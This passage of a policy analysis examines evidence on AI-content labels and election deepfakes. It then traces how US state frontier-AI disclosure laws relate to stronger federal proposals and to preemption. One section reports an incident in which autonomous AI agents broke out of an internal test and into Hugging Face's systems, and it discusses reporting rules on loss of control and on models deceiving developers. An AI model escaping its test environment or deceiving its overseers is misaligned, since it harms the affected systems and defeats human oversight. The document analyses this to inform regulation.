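But 70% is not the rate at which campaigns broke the law, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. The count also includes harmless uses, such as an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage. New York, which does require disclosure, offers a clearer case. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate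 for governor, in which AI-generated versions of two Democratic politicians make themselves look bad. The ad never mentions AI. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint about Blakeman's AI ads in August.

Disclosure is also the rule in most states. According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 31 states had laws on election deepfakes by June, and 28 of them required disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas instead prohibited certain deepfakes, even those with a warning. In many of the 28 states, a campaign can keep showing a fabricated confession as long as it adds the warning. Prohibitions don't always keep deepfakes out of campaigns either. In the Texas Senate race, an ad showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue that the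 real Talarico never gave.

### What labels do to belief

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that voters may recognise an ad as AI-generated and still absorb its misinformation. Experiments partly support this.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the claims were true, and half of the pictures were AI-generated. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and in a third group one post in three had a wrong or missing label. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not. The first figure comes from the paper, and the next two are estimates calculated from the coefficients of its statistical model.

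| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Up from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| True claim, AI picture | Down by roughly 5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | Down by roughly 3 points |
| True claim, human-made picture | No detectable change |

People seem to have taken the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture. They became more suspicious of anything labelled, true or false, and more trusting of false claims without a label. Overall, the labels made them slightly worse at telling true from false. On a scale where zero means guessing, their average score was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, those scores correspond to about 58% and 59% correct.

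That overall loss is tiny and barely statistically significant. The researchers also told participants to look for false claims, which probably made them more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. The pattern in the table is stronger evidence than the overall score because each of the table's three changes was unlikely to be due to chance.

AI labels on text can also make people doubt its accuracy without changing their views on policy. In an experiment with 3,861 British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but their support for policy stayed the same. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested 1,601 Americans with an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that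 an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

This doesn't necessarily mean the label failed. A good argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so readers have little reason to reject it when they learn that AI wrote it. Labels should matter much more for a video of a politician taking a bribe, which is evidence only if a camera recorded the event. But a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings.

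The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports on a study which found that AI labels could make false scientific claims more credible and lower trust in correct ones. Perhaps this happens because some readers expect a machine to be impartial about science. The result is surprising and comes from a single study, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

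### Sharing and the wording of labels

Plain AI labels don't seem to discourage people much from sharing false posts, which do more harm when they spread. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. AI-only labels had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, while warnings, with or without an AI label, discouraged sharing more. The EU and California require disclosure of how content was made, which is the kind of label that was less effective at discouraging sharing.

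Adding detail to a label may not help either. In a small experiment with 105 people, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not change engagement. Other studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label. Creators who expect this have a reason not to label their posts.

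### The implied truth effect

The rise in belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles the "implied truth effect" that Pennycook and co-authors described in 2020 in research on fact-checking. Warnings on some false stories make the stories without warnings seem more credible, because readers assume that an unmarked story has passed a check, when often nobody has checked it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

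In theory, an AI label should have a weaker effect of this kind, because it doesn't indicate whether the content is true. A missing label suggests at most that a person made the picture, and people can lie with real photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants still took a missing label as a sign of truth. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, the labels may have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older forms of deception. They also note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on pictures.

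Partial labelling could do more harm than good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an audience sees 300 false posts with AI pictures and, without any labels, believes 30% of them, or 90 posts. A platform labels 100 of the posts. Belief falls to 20% for those but rises to 36% for the other 200, so the audience now believes 92 posts.

| False posts | Number | Believed with no labels | Believed with partial labelling |
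|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the platform | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed by the platform | 200 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 300 | 90 | 92 |

Labels can reduce belief in the false posts that carry them and still leave the audience believing more falsehoods overall, because belief in unlabelled false posts can rise. If a platform labels a third of the false posts, a rise in belief in the rest cancels the benefit even if it is only half as large as the fall for the labelled ones. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, the rise and the fall were about equal, although the false claims that gained belief had human-made pictures.

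If the platform labelled 200 of the 300 posts and belief stayed at 20% for labelled posts and 36% for unlabelled ones, the total would drop to 76. However, people might rely more on labels as labels became more common. If belief in the 100 unlabelled posts rose to 50%, the total would return to 90.

### What failing labels mean for later laws

A label that misleads people does harm even if it has no effect on later legislation. It could also reduce demand for stronger rules. Three quarters of the people who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment wanted them on real platforms, although the labels had made them slightly worse at judging claims. This looks like the reassurance Edelman described, and in the carbon-tax experiments a weak remedy crowded out support for a stronger one when people overrated it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn legislators and platforms not to use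 labels as an excuse to drop other safeguards, but they did not ask whether seeing labels made people less willing to support measures such as a ban on political deepfakes.

The same failures can also help people who want stronger laws, because the audits measured them. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act and sits on the EU's working group on transparency of AI content, told Indicator that its March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". A figure like 15 of 105 is more useful to a legislator than a general suspicion that labels don't work. The audits also show that TikTok already attaches a machine-readable mark to posts it has labelled, so other platforms would find it hard to argue that they cannot.

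Journalists and academics have done most of this work so far, as Kaiser and a university did for the V-chip. The EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions can't be searched for labelling decisions, and the data platforms offer researchers leaves out the labels they have added, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts with their own software. If regulators want this evidence regularly, they will have to demand it or run the tests themselves.

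Legislators can act more easily on the audits' findings than on the experiments'. Requiring platforms to read and display every standard mark could have prevented 18 of the 23 failures in the September test. It is much harder to write a rule that stops people from taking a missing label as a sign of truth, and more complete labeling might strengthen that habit.

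## Have disclosure duties for AI developers led to stronger duties?

California's SB 1047, the first major American bill on the most powerful AI models, was stricter than any of the state laws that followed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. According to Mission Local, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill, calling the dangers "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

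Legislators proposed weaker requirements the year after SB 1047 was defeated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The disclosure laws came after that bill's defeat, so they can't have caused it, but they may have affected how soon its stricter provisions came back.

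### What each state took from the last

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, so a company can comply by publishing and following a poor plan. In July 2025, the same committee proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

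MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called SB 53 a small step that policymakers could build on. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) said other states might copy the law, and two soon did.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
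| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes, including anonymous internal reporting |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law largely follows the other two. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new audits as a move from transparency to verification.

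The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own published plan. They need a plan to check against, so the disclosure duty made the audit possible. The duty also limits what the audit can achieve, because a company that promises little can pass easily.

SB 1047 had already included an audit requirement, so the idea didn't come from the disclosure laws. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York initially passed a similar requirement, which is not in the final law. Illinois succeeded in requiring audits after two larger states had failed, but its audits will start two years later than SB 1047's would have.

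Two other parts of SB 315 make it easier to strengthen later. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents and recommend changes to the law, and developers must pay a share of the agency's costs. The law also lets a company comply by meeting equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore not excuse companies from the Illinois audits unless Congress expressly overrode them. California and New York have similar clauses without the audit condition.

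Industry resistance also softened. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company already writing plans and incident reports for California has less reason to oppose a similar law in Illinois. OpenAI may also have expected strict rules anyway and preferred to help shape them.

### An incident that nobody had to report

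On July 16, 2026, ten days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case to argue for better information-sharing duties.

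The Illinois law would probably have missed it too. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape that hurts nobody and involves no deception fits neither category. Illinois had borrowed the older laws' approach before anyone had tested it on a serious case.

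Politicians quickly used the incident to push for stronger rules. On July 23, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The same day, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits. One of them, Republican Erin Houchin, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring during training, giving its own incident as the reason (Goryachev, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, 2026).

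This is good evidence that disclosures can lead to proposals for stricter law, but the disclosures here were voluntary. None of the six sponsors quoted in the FRONTIER Act's announcement mentioned a safety plan or incident report filed under SB 53. They could hardly have cited the state's incident data, because California's first public summary is not due until 2027. SB 53 also makes companies send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, but outsiders do not see those. The law instead gave its critics a visible gap to point to.

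### Attempts to override the states

While states were adding duties, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that a Senate committee then tied the moratorium to broadband funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order under which states could lose federal funds over their AI laws. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, describes a bill to undo the order.

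Later proposals combined preemption with federal duties. A bill summarised by the Office of Sen. Blackburn would require large developers to manage catastrophic risk and publish reports, and would override state laws on the same subject. In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois laws, although Illinois's governor had not yet signed that state's bill, SB 315. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, up from $15 million.

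In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate AI model development. The draft would have overridden part of California's watermarking law, replacing a legal duty with voluntary federal standards. That would have left a gap like the one the federal spam law left in email labelling. The three-year limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject, much as the temporary clause on cigarette advertising had.

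The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was a narrower version. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targeted laws like the three state laws, and gives no expiry date. The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and barred other federal officials from restricting models on that ground.

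Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that passed committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

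By December the main proposals had dropped preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. None would override stronger state laws, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
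| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. It is the only one with a Republican backer. Obernolte, who co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally backing the revised bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may explain why they felt able to leave preemption out, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. None of the bills has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after this Congress ends in early January.

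In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily agreed with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on December 6 that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, a year before Illinois requires it. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary action reduced support for strict rules most when the whole industry took part, so this accord could plausibly crowd out stronger duties. Legislators have still drafted stricter bills but have not yet voted on them.

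### Is a weak federal law worse than none?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gave an early warning about weak federal disclosure laws. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argued that such a law would be as harmful as no regulation if it stopped states from demanding more, because the industry would look responsible without facing stricter state rules. The paper responded to a call for transparency rules by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It compared his proposal to a facial recognition law that Washington state passed with Microsoft's support. That law made audits optional, when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology.

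That comparison shows that a company can prefer a mild law to a ban, but not that the ban would otherwise have passed. The argument about preemption is stronger. Illinois could add audits only because no federal law stopped it, and a federal limit on state requirements modelled on SB 53 would have ruled them out. AI Now did not object to disclosure itself, which Brennan and colleagues called necessary and urgent. The state laws therefore support AI Now's warning about such limits, but they are evidence against the wider claim that disclosure laws prevent stronger ones.

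Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the bill's June draft disastrous because it would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its broad preemption.

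Supporters of a single standard say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued that one set would protect the public without slowing innovation, and that covering only the biggest spenders would spare start-ups. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, praised the July version for limiting preemption to a few subjects and generally letting states regulate how people use AI. An AI model is also the same product in every state, so the case for uniformity is stronger than it was for restaurant menus.

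So far, though, the three state laws differ little. They share most of their definitions, and Crowell & Moring concluded that together they had effectively created a national standard. A company that prepares for Illinois's audits and 72-hour reports will have done much of the work needed to comply with the other two. The argument for one federal rule would be stronger if states began to require conflicting tests.

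Some campaigners who want an international ban on superintelligent AI doubt that laws like SB 53 can prevent a catastrophe, and think time spent on them would usually be better spent on stronger measures. They still see these laws as mildly good, because safety tests and whistleblower protections may reveal danger early, and a later ban would need regulators who know which companies can build advanced systems. On this view, it is fine for an organisation to publicly endorse a weak bill, which takes little time, but it may not be worth devoting the organisation to the bill for a year.

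Whether a weak bill delays or helps stronger regulation depends on how much time is left and whether the bill competes with a stronger one. SB 53 had no serious rival in 2025, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047. Campaigners now have three stronger federal proposals to work on, so they would give up more by spending a year on a disclosure law than they did in 2025.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

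These arguments all concern how a weak law affects later laws. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak law could also reduce safety directly. In their model, one company, the general developer, builds an AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The general developer decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. Safer products earn more, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

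Let g be the safety the general developer builds in and s the safety of the finished product. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals s and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, their profits are

general developer: s/2 − g²
specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, just below what the market already provides. The general developer can then add nothing, because the specialist will have to make up the difference and will still earn a tiny profit. The product's safety falls to 0.49.

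| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | Minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety built in by the general developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| General developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The loss in this example is small, but it can be larger. With the same formulas and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by ignoring the rule and building in its usual 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist alone lowers safety.

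The last column shows the proposed remedy, in which the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies. The product is then safer and both companies earn more. A simple promise between them would not achieve this, because once the general developer had done its part, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had agreed. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

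The backfiring result depends on several assumptions. The specialist must be able to supply whatever safety the general developer leaves out, which seems realistic for filtering a chatbot's answers but less so for correcting an AI model that deceives its users. The paper also assumes that the specialist can't switch to a safer supplier and that companies always obey the rule. It treats safety as a single number that customers pay for, although the same effect appears in its computer simulations when companies also choose performance.

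The three state laws don't fit the dangerous case, because they regulate general developers. A federal law that required general developers to publish plans, but left states free to regulate only the use of AI, would be closer to it. Such a law would set no minimum level of safety, so general developers could leave more of the safety work to the specialists that states regulate. Whether they would is an empirical question outside the model's scope.

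### Was it public alarm?

The sequence from disclosure to audits to proposed licensing is consistent with policy sequencing, but growing fear of AI could also have produced it. Bullock dates a marked change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. A bill to monitor self-improving AI responds directly to that statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. By September, two senators from opposite parties wanted a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

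Alarm explains the strongest parts of the new proposals better than the state laws do. Emergency shutdown orders, approval before release and limits on the growth of capabilities have no counterpart in SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. The Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. SB 1047, which also contained strict duties, failed when there was much less alarm.

The state laws better explain how the bills define their terms and organise their duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) grouped the three state laws together as ones the June draft might override, and that draft reused much of their structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft departed from the state laws by not requiring the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and by leaving out models that deceive their developers. The July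 bill restored both features. The June draft had also dropped the requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control counts as an incident, weeks before the Hugging Face attack exposed the problem with that requirement, and the July bill did not restore it.

Trahan and Obernolte had published their draft seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so alarm over the incident could not have prompted their call for audits, though the Mythos announcement may have. After the incident, they had a bill ready within two days, with definitions that three states had already enacted. Without those state laws, Congress would probably still have heard demands for emergency powers that week, but it would have had less tested legal language for drafting them and no state audit requirement to build on.
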